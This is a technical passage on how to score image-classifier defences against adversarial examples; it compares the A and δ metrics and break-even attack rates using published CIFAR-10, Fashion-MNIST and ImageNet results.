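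ECOC is the clearest exception. Each of its networks predicts only some bits of a codeword, which is simpler than choosing a label, so Mahmood and colleagues kept the small networks from the defence's original code and combined four of them. They subtracted the V of a single ResNet56 or VGG16. The result includes the effects of both the codes and replacing one large network with four small ones. A matched baseline would be four of the same small networks with ordinary outputs.

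k-WTA uses the same architecture as the vanilla ResNet56, but the researchers built it in PyTorch and the vanilla classifier in Keras. They attribute k-WTA's lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to differences between the two libraries, and suggest that the lower accuracy accounts for its slightly negative gains. This is doubtful, because ADP's gains are almost as negative even though its clean accuracy is higher than the vanilla classifier's. The researchers say they have no adequate explanation for the ADP result. Training an ordinary ResNet56 in PyTorch would have shown how much of the 12.4-point loss was due to k-WTA. The k-WTA results for the attacker with 25% of the Fashion-MNIST data also contain an error or a failed run. Clean accuracy drops by 85 points there, compared with 0.5 for every other attacker.

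ComDefend's 8.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 could come from depth alone. ComDefend leaves the vanilla network unchanged, but the two networks it places in front act as extra layers, and earlier work had found that deeper networks resist transferred adversarial examples better. Mahmood and colleagues ask why one would not use a deeper ResNet instead. Comparing ComDefend with a shallower vanilla classifier cannot rule out depth as the cause of the gain.

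The researchers also tested several defences on datasets they were not designed for. BaRT and Feature Distillation were developed on ImageNet, whose images are far larger. BaRT had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt it with advice from its designers. For Feature Distillation, they tried 100 combinations of compression settings on each dataset, but none gave both good clean accuracy and good defence accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. They calibrated the statistical test in Odds on perturbations of 0.005 and 0.015, much smaller than the 0.05 and 0.1 they allowed the attacker. A gain near zero may therefore reflect a poor fit to small images or large perturbations rather than a flaw in the defence's underlying idea.

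None of this changes the count of seven, because under MIM on CIFAR-10 a better baseline would have to add 28 points to ECOC's gain and 37 to k-WTA's before either crossed the threshold. But this does make the sign of the smaller gains unreliable.

### The cost outside the score

A does not include the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 gains 17.4 points more than BUZz-2 but loses 9.4 points more clean accuracy, and A would still rank it first if that extra loss were 40 points. Mahmood and colleagues do show the drop next to the gains in their charts, and one of their main conclusions is that "Security is not free (yet)", because every defence that gains more than 25 points loses clean accuracy.

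Printing the two numbers side by side makes it obvious when a defence gives up a lot of clean accuracy for little security. On Fashion-MNIST, Odds loses 18.1 points of clean accuracy and gains only 2.4 points of security. For a defence such as BUZz-8, where both numbers are large, the reader has to decide how much clean accuracy a point of security is worth. The δ score has one such weighting built in.

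### Which images the attacker started from

The definition of D used so far counts only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues describe the sample as 1,000 clean examples for each defence but do not say whether the defence had to classify them correctly first.

Their published results give strong evidence. C&W examples rarely transfer, so the errors that remain under this attack are mostly errors the classifier would have made anyway. If the sample included those images, D should be close to clean accuracy. If it excluded them, D should be close to 100%. These are the CIFAR-10 figures for untargeted C&W, calculated from the gains that Mahmood and colleagues report:

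| System | Clean accuracy | D, pure attack | D, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.8% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| DistC | 83.2% | 81.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| BaRT-10 | 48.7% | 46.6% | 58.1% |
| Odds | 71.4% | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 99.8% | 100% |

Under the pure attack, every system in the table that must give a label scores within four points of its clean accuracy. The researchers evidently used one set of images for all of these systems, including images that individual defences misclassify even without an attack. This fits their statement that the pure attack uses the same adversarial examples against every defence. Under the adaptive attack, Feature Distillation scores 25 points above its clean accuracy, which would be impossible if the test included the images it misclassifies without an attack.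 For this attack, they almost certainly started from images that the defence being tested had classified correctly.

Randomness can explain the low adaptive score that makes BaRT-10 look like an exception. If BaRT-10 labels a picture correctly half the time, the picture may pass the check before the attack and then fail on the next try, whatever the attacker does. Some of the attacks counted as successful are therefore due only to BaRT's inconsistency.

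So D has two meanings in the same paper. In the adaptive results it is 1 − α, as defined earlier, which leaves out any loss of clean accuracy. In the pure results, for a defence that always assigns a class, it is accuracy under attack, so clean errors lower the gain. Feature Distillation gains only 1.0 point under the pure MIM attack on CIFAR-10. If its clean errors stay errors under attack, dividing each classifier's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy gives about 55% for the defence and 41% for the vanilla classifier, a gain of about 14 points.

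Odds and BUZz are scored differently in the pure results because returning ⊥ for an attacked image counts as a success. Their clean errors can therefore count as successes, while the other seven defences' clean errors remain failures.

Odds and BUZz are also the only defences that gain at least 25 points under the pure attack on CIFAR-10. Odds reaches this only against the fast gradient sign method, where it gains 31.4 points. If all of its errors on clean images were rejections that counted as successes, its gain on images it had labelled correctly before the attack could be as small as 3 points, measured over the whole sample. The same worst-case calculation gives about 26 points for BUZz-8, so its advantage does not depend on how rejections are counted.

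The difference in samples also affects the comparison between pure and adaptive attacks on Fashion-MNIST, because the pure attack's success rate includes clean errors and the adaptive attack's does not. For defences that always answer, adapting therefore probably helps the attacker more than the published success rates suggest. Multiplying the adaptive D by clean accuracy gives accuracy under attack, but doing the same with the pure D would count the clean errors twice.

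## The same defences ranked both ways

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues published the clean accuracy and the gain over vanilla for every defence they tested. Those figures are enough to calculate δ, so the same defences can be ranked on both scores. The δ values and rankings below are calculated from the published figures and are not reported in the paper.

These calculations assume that D leaves out images the defence got wrong before the attack, as the adaptive results suggest. The researchers also write that they strictly follow the attack set-up of the buffer zone paper, in which Mahmood and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images that the defence had labelled correctly. The assumption is weakest for BaRT, whose answers vary from one try to the next.

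### When two defences change places

Take two defences, i and j, with clean accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ and defence accuracies Dᵢ and Dⱼ under the same attack. Then

- i has the better A if Dᵢ > Dⱼ
- i has the better δ if pᵢDᵢ > pⱼDⱼ

V and p drop out because they are the same for both defences. A defence that is ahead on both D and clean accuracy comes first on both scores. The scores disagree only if i has the higher D, j has the higher clean accuracy, and

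Dᵢ / Dⱼ < pⱼ / pᵢ

The comparison therefore depends on relative changes. A defence that raises D by 10% breaks even on δ when its clean accuracy falls by about 9%. On A, no loss of clean accuracy would offset that gain.

A and δ can rank BUZz-2 and BUZz-8 differently on CIFAR-10 under untargeted MIM with the adaptive attacker. BUZz-2 has a clean accuracy of 85.1%, which is 1.12 times BUZz-8's 75.7%. Against an attacker with 1% of the training data, BUZz-8 has a D of 99.3%, which is 1.11 times BUZz-2's 89.6%. BUZz-8 therefore has the better A, but BUZz-2 has the better δ because 1.11 is less than 1.12. Against an attacker with 25% of the data, the ratio of the D values rises to 1.17, and BUZz-8 is ahead on both scores. With all the data the ratio is 1.23, so BUZz-8 could lose another 6 or 7 points of clean accuracy before BUZz-2 overtook it on δ.

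V does affect comparisons between different attacks, datasets or network architectures. Against an attacker with all the training data, BUZz-8 has a D of 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on Fashion-MNIST. The gains are 66.7 and 80.9 points, because V is 25.9% for the CIFAR-10 network and 11.1% for the Fashion-MNIST one. The δ values are nearly equal, at 0.227 and 0.220. BUZz-8 adds more on Fashion-MNIST because the undefended network was more vulnerable, but it isn't any safer there.

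### Beating no defence on only one score

The vanilla classifier has an A of zero and a δ of p − pV. A defence beats it on A if D is above V, and on δ if p_d × D is above p × V. The second condition is the same as

D > V × p / p_d

If the defence lowers clean accuracy, p / p_d is more than 1 and this threshold is higher than V. A defence whose D falls between the two values scores better than no defence on A but not on δ. The gap between them is V × γ / p_d, which shrinks to zero as V does. If an attack fooled the vanilla classifier every time, any defence that protected even one image would beat it on both scores.

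If V is high, the threshold can exceed 100%, and then even a perfect D is not enough. This happens when γ is larger than p − pV, which means that the defence costs more clean accuracy than the attack takes from the vanilla classifier. Odds is in this position against the weakest attacker:

| Attacker's share of training data | V | D that Odds needs to beat vanilla on δ | Actual D of Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
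| 1% | 79.3% | 103.1% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 55.3% | 61.1% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 50.9% | 58.8% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 33.7% | 57.8% |

Installing the Odds defence lowers accuracy by 21.4 points before any attack, which is more than the 19.2 points the vanilla classifier loses to an attacker with 1% of the data. Yet A is positive in every row, and the smallest gain is 10.4 points.

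Similar cases appear in the 2020 buffer zone supplement, where Mahmood and colleagues list both D and δ for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. V is 81%, and three of the fourteen defences have a higher D than the vanilla classifier but a worse δ. One of them is BUZz8, which has a D of 97% but would need 0.81 × 0.93 / 0.76, or 99%, to match the vanilla classifier's δ. Another of the fourteen takes a majority vote over slightly perturbed copies of the picture. Its D is only 85%, but it lowers clean accuracy by only one point, and its δ of 0.15 is better than the 0.19 for BUZz8.

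The opposite disagreement can occur only when a defence has a higher clean accuracy than the vanilla classifier. In *Beware the Black-Box*, only ADP does. Under the untargeted fast gradient sign method, when the attacker has all the CIFAR-10 training data, ADP has an A of −0.2 points, but its accuracy under attack is 0.3 points above vanilla. Both differences are far too small to matter.

### An attacker with 500 pictures

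One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 pictures. Against this attacker V is 79.3%, and p is 92.78%. These are the full calculations for ECOC and Odds, starting from the published gain and clean-accuracy drop:

**ECOC**
- D = 0.793 + 0.140 = 0.933
- p_d = 0.9278 − 0.0369 = 0.8909
- δ = 0.9278 − 0.8909 × 0.933 = 0.097

**Odds**
- D = 0.793 + 0.104 = 0.897
- p_d = 0.9278 − 0.2140 = 0.7138
- δ = 0.9278 − 0.7138 × 0.897 = 0.288

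The next table does the same for every version of every defence. It is in order of A, which is in percentage points.

| System | Clean accuracy | D | A | δ | Place on A | Place on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 99.3% | 20.0 | 0.177 | 1 | 5 |
| ECOC | 89.1% | 93.3% | 14.0 | 0.097 | 2 | 1 |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 90.2% | 10.9 | 0.129 | 3 | 2 |
| Odds | 71.4% | 89.7% | 10.4 | 0.288 | 4 | 10 |
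| BaRT-1 | 85.8% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 0.159 | 5= | 3 |
| BUZz-2 | 85.1% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 0.166 | 5= | 4 |
| DistC | 83.5% | 80.0% | 0.7 | 0.260 | 7 | 9 |
| Vanilla | 92.8% | 79.3% | 0 | 0.192 | 8 | 6 |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 77.5% | −1.8 | 0.250 | 9 | 8 |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 75.7% | −3.6 | 0.388 | 10 | 12 |
| BaRT-4 | 74.4% | 73.3% | −6.0 | 0.382 | 11 | 11 |
| ADP | 94.3% | 73.1% | −6.2 | 0.238 | 12 | 7 |
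| BaRT-7 | 60.9% | 58.5% | −20.8 | 0.572 | 13 | 13 |
| BaRT-10 | 48.7% | 46.8% | −32.5 | 0.700 | 14 | 14 |

BUZz-8 stops nearly every attack and ranks first on A by six points. It ranks fifth on δ, behind four systems that are fooled more often but classify more clean images correctly. Odds, BaRT-1 and BUZz-2 are almost level on A, but Odds is about 12 points behind the other two on δ, almost entirely because of its lower clean accuracy.

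Some of these ranks are uncertain because each system was tested on about 1,000 attacked images. The 0.7-point gap between BaRT-1 and BUZz-2 on δ is too small to be meaningful. BUZz-8 leads the vanilla classifier by 1.5 points, only slightly more than the standard error, so on δ it is unclear whether BUZz-8 is worth using against this attacker. Odds scores 9.5 points below vanilla, about five times the standard error, and ECOC scores 8 points above BUZz-8 on δ. Both of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

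ECOC's first place also depends heavily on the attacker being this weak. If the attacker has 25% of the data, ECOC's D drops from 93.3% to 41.4%, and ECOC is worse than no defence on both scores. The defence chosen by δ from the table above would therefore have been a bad choice if the attacker then collected more pictures, while BUZz-8, the choice by A, would still have protected the classifier.

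### Attackers with more data

With all the training data, the attacker pushes V down to 25.9%, and the two orders look much more alike:

| System | Clean accuracy | D | A | δ | Place on A | Place on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | 66.7 | 0.227 | 1 | 1 |
| BUZz-2 | 85.1% | 75.2% | 49.3 | 0.288 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds | 71.4% | 57.8% | 31.9 | 0.515 | 3 | 3 |
| BaRT-4 | 75.1% | 44.3% | 18.4 | 0.595 | 4 | 5 |
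| BaRT-7 | 61.1% | 42.6% | 16.7 | 0.667 | 5 | 8 |
| BaRT-1 | 85.7% | 39.8% | 13.9 | 0.587 | 6 | 4 |
| Feature Distillation | 71.3% | 39.7% | 13.8 | 0.645 | 7 | 7 |
| BaRT-10 | 48.7% | 38.2% | 12.3 | 0.742 | 8 | 12 |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 34.3% | 8.4 | 0.624 | 9 | 6 |
| Vanilla | 92.8% | 25.9% | 0 | 0.687 | 10 | 9 |
| DistC | 83.2% | 24.9% | −1.0 | 0.721 | 11 | 10 |
| ECOC | 89.1% | 22.9% | −3.0 | 0.724 | 12 | 11 |
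| ADP | 94.3% | 14.7% | −11.2 | 0.789 | 13 | 13 |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 13.5% | −12.4 | 0.810 | 14 | 14 |

The 0.227 for BUZz-8 is close to the 0.22 that Mahmood and colleagues reported for the same design in 2020, which is a useful check on the method.

BUZz-8, BUZz-2 and Odds now lead on both scores, and ADP and k-WTA are last on both. The rankings differ in the middle, where eight defences have D values between 22.9% and 44.3% and clean accuracies between 48.7% and 89.1%. Only BaRT-10 does better than the vanilla classifier on A but worse on δ.

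Counting pairs gives a fuller picture. The fourteen systems form 91 pairs, and for each attacker one can count the pairs that A and δ put in opposite orders:

| Dataset and attacker's share of training data | V | Pairs in opposite orders | Better than vanilla on A but not on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 79.3% | 17 | Odds, DistC |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 59.7% | 10 | Odds |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 42.6% | 9 | BaRT-4 |
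| CIFAR-10, 75% | 39.2% | 10 | BaRT-1, BaRT-4, BaRT-7, Feature Distillation |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 25.9% | 9 | BaRT-10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 47.5% | 12 | Odds, BaRT-6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100% | 11.1% | 3 | Odds |

The two orders converge as V falls, but not steadily. On CIFAR-10, all the convergence comes between the attackers with 1% and 25% of the data. V then falls by more than half, from 59.7% to 25.9%, but the number of reversed pairs hardly changes.

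The order of two defences depends only on the ratios of their D values and clean accuracies, not on V. A stronger attack brings the two orders together by spreading out the D values. Against the attacker with 500 pictures, the six best systems on A have D values between 89.6% and 99.3%, a ratio of at most 1.11, while their clean accuracies differ by a ratio of up to 1.25. Clean accuracy therefore decides most of the δ order among them. Against the attacker with all the data, the D of BUZz-8 is 1.6 times that of Odds and 2.7 times that of ComDefend, and their clean accuracies differ too little to reverse that order. The D values in the middle of the table never spread out like this, so the two orders still differ there.

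V sets the width of the gap between the two conditions for beating no defence, but a defence can fall inside even a narrow gap if its D is close to V. At 75% of the CIFAR-10 data, four defences fall inside the gap, all with gains of 6.5 points or less. On Fashion-MNIST, with V at 11.1%, the gap for Odds is 2.7 points wide, and Odds falls inside it with a gain of 2.4 points. Its accuracy under attack there is 0.2 points below vanilla, so in practice Odds does not improve security.

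### How much BaRT's randomness matters

The δ values for BaRT are probably too high. D already counts some of BaRT's random errors as successful attacks, and multiplying by clean accuracy penalises BaRT for its inconsistency a second time.

The untargeted C&W attack allows a rough correction because its examples rarely transfer. Under C&W with all the training data, BaRT-10 repeats its correct label only 58.1% of the time, and most of the failures must come from BaRT-10 itself rather than the attack. Under MIM the figure is 38.2%, about two thirds as high. Two thirds of BaRT-10's clean accuracy is 32%, compared with the 18.6% that the simple product gives. The vanilla classifier gets 24%, so after the correction BaRT-10 beats it on both scores, and A and δ agree completely about which defences are better than no defence against this attacker.

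The same correction puts BaRT-4 level with Odds on δ. Against the attacker with 500 pictures, it moves BaRT-1 from third place to second, with a δ of about 0.10, close to ECOC's. BaRT-4, BaRT-7 and BaRT-10 remain worse than vanilla there. The correction assumes that the attack reduces BaRT's accuracy by the same proportion on every picture, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A direct measurement would require attacking a fixed set of test pictures, including those BaRT misclassifies, and averaging over many runs.

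### A system that rejects almost everything

The two scores are furthest apart for a system that hardly ever gives an answer. Suppose a system labels only the easiest 1% of clean pictures, gets them all right and returns ⊥ for the rest, and no attack can make it mislabel that 1%. Its D is 100%, so its A is 1 − V, the highest possible. Against the strongest CIFAR-10 attacker that would be 74.1 points, well ahead of BUZz-8. Its δ would be 0.928 − 0.01, or 0.918, close to the worst possible value of 0.928. Every defence in the tables above has a lower δ. If the system rejected the last 1% as well, D would be undefined, because no correctly labelled pictures would be left to attack.

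A designer can move towards this extreme simply by raising a confidence threshold. In the 2020 experiments, Mahmood and colleagues put three thresholds on a single vanilla network for CIFAR-10:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | D | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 28% | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 52% | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 77% | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 79% | 89% | 0.22 |

Both scores improve with each row of the table, at least against this substitute attack. But accuracy under attack is already 70% at a threshold of 0.99, and it can't exceed clean accuracy. If a stricter threshold pushed clean accuracy below 70%, δ would have to get worse, while A could keep rising.

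δ gets the sensible answer only because it leaves out rejections of pictures that the defence also failed to label before the attack, so this result is not enough to conclude that δ handles rejection correctly and A does not. If those rejections counted as successes, a system that rejects everything would handle 100% of attacked pictures properly. Replacing p_d × D with 100% in δ would then give 0.93 − 1, or −0.07, the best possible score.

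This affects the real rankings, since Odds and BUZz both use ⊥. Under the pure version of the untargeted C&W attack, where the test pictures include ones the defence gets wrong even without an attack, Odds returns a wrong label for only 6.6% of pictures. It fails on 28.6% of clean pictures, so roughly 22 points of those failures must be rejections. If Odds also rejected all those pictures after the attacker with 500 pictures altered them, it would handle about 86% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 74% for the vanilla classifier. For BUZz-8, where nearly all clean errors are rejections, the figure would be about 99%, which would return it to first place, its rank under A.

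These are upper limits, because an attack may turn some rejections into wrong labels. Even so, the tenth place of Odds on δ depends largely on how one counts a picture that it rejects both with and without an attack. For a system that has to produce a label, such as an automatic sorting line, that picture is a failure, and δ correctly counts it as one. If people can check every rejected picture, including more than a fifth of all ordinary pictures, Odds is probably better than no defence against this attacker.

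## How often attacks must come for a defence to pay

Most real systems receive a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and neither clean accuracy nor δ measures performance on such a mixture. In the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recommended choosing the model that does best on a test set with the same proportion of adversarial examples as the system will receive in use.

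### The break-even share

Let q be the attack share, the fraction of inputs that are adversarial. The vanilla classifier is right on a share p of clean inputs and p(1 − α) of attacked ones, so its expected accuracy is

(1 − q)p + qp(1 − α) = p(1 − qα)

A defence with clean accuracy p_d, under an attack that succeeds at a rate of α_d, has an expected accuracy of p_d(1 − qα_d). Setting the two equal gives the share of attacks at which the defence breaks even:

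q* = γ / (pα − p_dα_d)

If G is the defence's gain in accuracy under attack, p_dD − pV, the formula becomes q* = γ / (γ + G). For example, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 20 points gives a net gain once more than 5 in 25 inputs, or 20%, are attacks. A defence that lowers clean accuracy never gives a net gain if G is zero or negative.

Expected accuracy equals clean accuracy at q = 0 and p_d × D at q = 1, where it ranks defences the same way as δ. No value of q gives the same ranking as A, the gain over vanilla, because two defences with the same D tie on A. If D is above zero, the one with higher clean accuracy has higher expected accuracy at every attack share.

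Goodfellow also commented on the two extremes in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of the field that he co-wrote. In a passage giving his own view, he said that assuming an attacker is never present is unrealistically optimistic in most cases, and that assuming one is always present is unrealistically pessimistic.

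### Goodfellow's three models

Goodfellow's example compares three ImageNet classifiers. One has no defence, and another uses M-PGD, a form of adversarial training that mixes clean and adversarial images in equal parts. The adversarial images are made with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts from a random point within the permitted change and takes repeated small gradient steps.

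The remaining classifier uses adversarial logit pairing (ALP), from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are the raw scores a network gives each label before converting them to probabilities. ALP trains the network to give a clean image and its adversarial version similar logits by adding a penalty when the logits differ.

Goodfellow plotted each model's accuracy against the share of inputs that are adversarial. ALP overtakes the undefended network when that share reaches about 7.1%, and M-PGD is never the best choice.

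The ALP paper gives most of the numbers behind such a plot. Kannan and colleagues report the accuracy of all three models under white-box targeted attacks of up to ten steps, and a clean accuracy of 72% for ALP. If the plot uses the same figures, the 7.1% threshold fixes the missing clean accuracy of the undefended network:

γ = (0.071 / 0.929) × (27.9 − 0.7) = 2.1 points

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
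|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 74.1% (inferred) | 0.7% |
| M-PGD | between 72% and 73.8% (inferred) | 3.9% |
| ALP | 72% | 27.9% |

At every attack share, either ALP or the undefended network does better than M-PGD, although M-PGD has higher clean accuracy than ALP and higher accuracy under attack than the undefended network. The range for M-PGD follows from this. ALP gains 27.2 points under attack and loses 2.1 points of clean accuracy, or about 13 points gained for each point lost. M-PGD gains only 3.2 points under attack, so at ALP's rate it would lose about a quarter of a point of clean accuracy. It must have lost more than that, or it would have been the best model for some attack shares near 7%.

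The threshold depends on the undefended classifier's accuracy. In the 2020 buffer zone supplement, the undefended ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 78%. Compared with that classifier, ALP would lose 6 points of clean accuracy and break even at an attack rate of 18%.

### ALP under a longer attack

Goodfellow warned that measured accuracies under attack are usually upper bounds, because a smarter attack might lower them. Within weeks, this happened to ALP when Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code cut the model's accuracy significantly. Their own version of the attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% for targeted attacks and 0.1% for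 untargeted ones. ALP had made the error surface bumpier, so gradient steps took longer to find a successful change but still found one.

Engstrom and colleagues put the undefended network's accuracy at roughly 0% under the same attack. If we take that as zero instead of 0.7%, and ALP's accuracy as 0.6% instead of 27.9%, ALP has a gain of 0.6 points against a loss of 2.1. The break-even share rises from 7.1% to 78%, and to about 95% for untargeted attacks. Even these figures are generous to ALP, since "roughly 0%" is too imprecise to rule out that the 0.6-point gain is zero.

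This redrawn comparison combines results from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published results came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also write in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the broken model was trained on clean examples plus the pairing penalty, while Kannan and colleagues mostly advocated combining ALP with M-PGD.

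Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions on Tiny ImageNet, a scaled-down ImageNet, and reported every accuracy used in the break-even formula. Their strongest attack used 400 steps and 100 random starting points per image. The break-even shares in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step attack | Under strongest attack | q*, 10-step | q*, strongest |
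|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | | |
| Clean images + ALP | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% | pays at any share | no clear difference |
| Half adversarial (M-PGD) | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% | 24% | 43% |
| Half adversarial + ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 26% | 37% |
| All adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% | 35% | 43% |
| All adversarial + ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% | 43% | 50% |

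Under the ten-step attack, ALP on clean images appears to add 13 points of security with no loss of clean accuracy, but this gain disappears under the strongest attack. Combining ALP with half-adversarial training still helps under the strongest attack, but it is worthwhile only once the attack share reaches 37%, far above 7.1%. M-PGD is again never the best choice under the strongest attack, so that part of Goodfellow's conclusion still holds here.

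The defence in the last row has the best δ under the strongest attack, but it beats fully adversarial training without ALP only when more than about 95% of inputs are attacks. Its lead of 0.2 points is two images out of the 1,000 tested, and its clean accuracy is 4.2 points lower.

The threshold also depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the clean-image version of ALP keeps 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points, so the threshold is below 1%. On CIFAR-10 it keeps 10.7% under attack and loses 11.5 points on clean images, which raises the threshold to 52%.

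Adversarial training may still be worthwhile on ImageNet, despite M-PGD's poor result there. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network on adversarial images only, using 30 PGD steps for each batch. With no other defence, it scored 49.7% under a ten-step targeted attack, compared with 3.9% for M-PGD. Their best model, which also filters noise inside the network, still scored 42.6% after 2,000 steps. If a defence like that lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and the undefended network scored zero under attack, the two would have equal overall accuracy when 19% of inputs were attacked.

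### Thresholds for the black-box defences

The same formula applies to the CIFAR-10 results that Mahmood and colleagues published for their adaptive black-box attack. Against the attacker with 1% of the training data, the calculation for ECOC is

q* = 0.0369 / (0.9278 × 0.207 − 0.8909 × 0.067) = 0.0369 / 0.132 = 0.28

Here are the thresholds for five defences against the weakest and strongest attackers:

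| Defence | q*, attacker with 1% of the data | q*, attacker with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| ECOC | 28% | never pays |
| ComDefend | 41% | 40% |
| BUZz-2 | 74% | 16% |
| BUZz-8 | 92% | 27% |
| Odds | never pays | 55% |

The 92% threshold for BUZz-8 is very uncertain because of sampling error. The true threshold could be as low as about 80%, or there may be no attack share at which BUZz-8 is worth using. In any case, ECOC is more accurate than BUZz-8 here, both on clean inputs and under attack, so BUZz-8 is not the best choice at any attack share, even though it ranks first on A.

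Against the attacker with all the data, BUZz-8 leads on both A and δ. However, its eight-network design loses 9.4 more points of clean accuracy than BUZz-2 and is only 6.1 points more accurate under attack, so BUZz-2 has the higher expected accuracy unless more than about 61% of inputs are attacks. Choosing BUZz-8 because A and δ agree would therefore be a mistake for most plausible systems.

ADP shows the opposite pattern because its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the vanilla classifier's. It is the better choice only when the attack rate is below about 24% for the weakest attacker and 13% for the strongest. This advantage probably has little to do with security, since ADP combines three networks and the vanilla classifier is a single network.

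### When some errors cost more than others

Goodfellow assumed for simplicity that all errors are equally costly. Suppose instead that an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on a clean input. The defence then pays when qkG is more than (1 − q)γ, so

q* = γ / (γ + kG)

| Defence and attacker | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOC, 1% of the data | 79% | 28% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
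| BUZz-8, 1% of the data | 99% | 92% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BUZz-2, all the data | 66% | 16% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Odds still never pays against the weakest attacker, however large k is, because its G is negative.

High values of k suit a system where a successful attack does serious harm. A high k is also a better reason to use δ than the assumption that every input is an attack. With k at 100 and an attack share of 1%, attacked inputs carry slightly more than half the total weight. As k grows, the ranking approaches the δ ranking, even if attacks remain rare.

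But k can also be below 1. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where hiding an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through. Spammers send a lot of email, so q is high. That favours a defence, but less than it would if each successful attack did more harm.

Rejections and wrong labels need separate penalties. BUZz-8 returns ⊥ for nearly all of the 24.3% of clean images it fails to label correctly, while the vanilla classifier gives a wrong label to 7.2%. If the penalty for a rejection is less than about 0.3 times that for a wrong label, BUZz-8 has the lower total penalty even when nobody attacks. However, a vanilla classifier with a confidence threshold could trade wrong labels for rejections in much the same way, and would be a fairer baseline for a defence that rejects inputs.

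### Attackers who react

The formula treats q as fixed, but Goodfellow acknowledged that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. A defence could therefore be worth using below the formula's threshold if it discouraged attacks. Suppose 25% of the inputs to the vanilla classifier are attacks by the attacker with 1% of the data. ECOC would not be worth using if that share stayed the same, but it would be if installing it cut the share to below about 19%.

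A determined attacker might instead try more often. If attempts are independent, an attacker who continues until one works needs about 5 images on average to fool the vanilla classifier and 15 to fool ECOC, so the defended system would receive three times as many adversarial images. An attacker who finds an image that works can also send it repeatedly, as Goodfellow pointed out, so a single rare mistake can account for a large share of the errors.

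For some systems, an attacker needs to succeed only once, as when a thief unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for the phone's owner. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker with 1% of the data would almost certainly fool ECOC at least once, but would have about a 50% chance of fooling BUZz-8 at least once. BUZz-8 is clearly the better defence here, although its expected accuracy is lower at every q. The ranking by A is therefore the useful one, at least as long as the clean errors of BUZz-8 are harmless rejections and the attacker has no better method.

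Gilmer and colleagues doubt that attackers would use such methods. They looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Only attacks of the kind used in the test count towards q in the formula, so those attacks alone must reach the 7.1% threshold for ALP to pay.

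They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. On CIFAR-10 this would take about 14 images for the vanilla classifier and 3 or 4 for Feature Distillation, which makes more errors on clean images. Lower clean accuracy therefore also reduces security against this attack. Gilmer and colleagues showed that a simple attack could easily fool an adversarially trained MNIST network that had withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. They drew a line at random across the digit, which fooled the network after a median of six queries.

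The paper's majority view is that any fall in clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure unless there is good evidence about the attacker. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the reasoning that a classifier which errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Images produced by the fast gradient sign method occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, yet nearly all of them fool an undefended network. In his view, it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. This seems right for attackers with some expertise, but the test set attack is a reasonable concern with all the others.

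An owner rarely knows q, partly because the system fails to notice successful adversarial images. But the owner can assume a value for q and use the formula to work out how harmful an error on an attacked image must be to justify the defence. If one input in 1,000 is an attack by someone with all the CIFAR-10 training data, BUZz-2 is worth using only if such an error does at least 190 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A company that sorts holiday photographs can reject the defence on that basis without measuring q precisely.

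## Graph network defences against an equally attacked baseline

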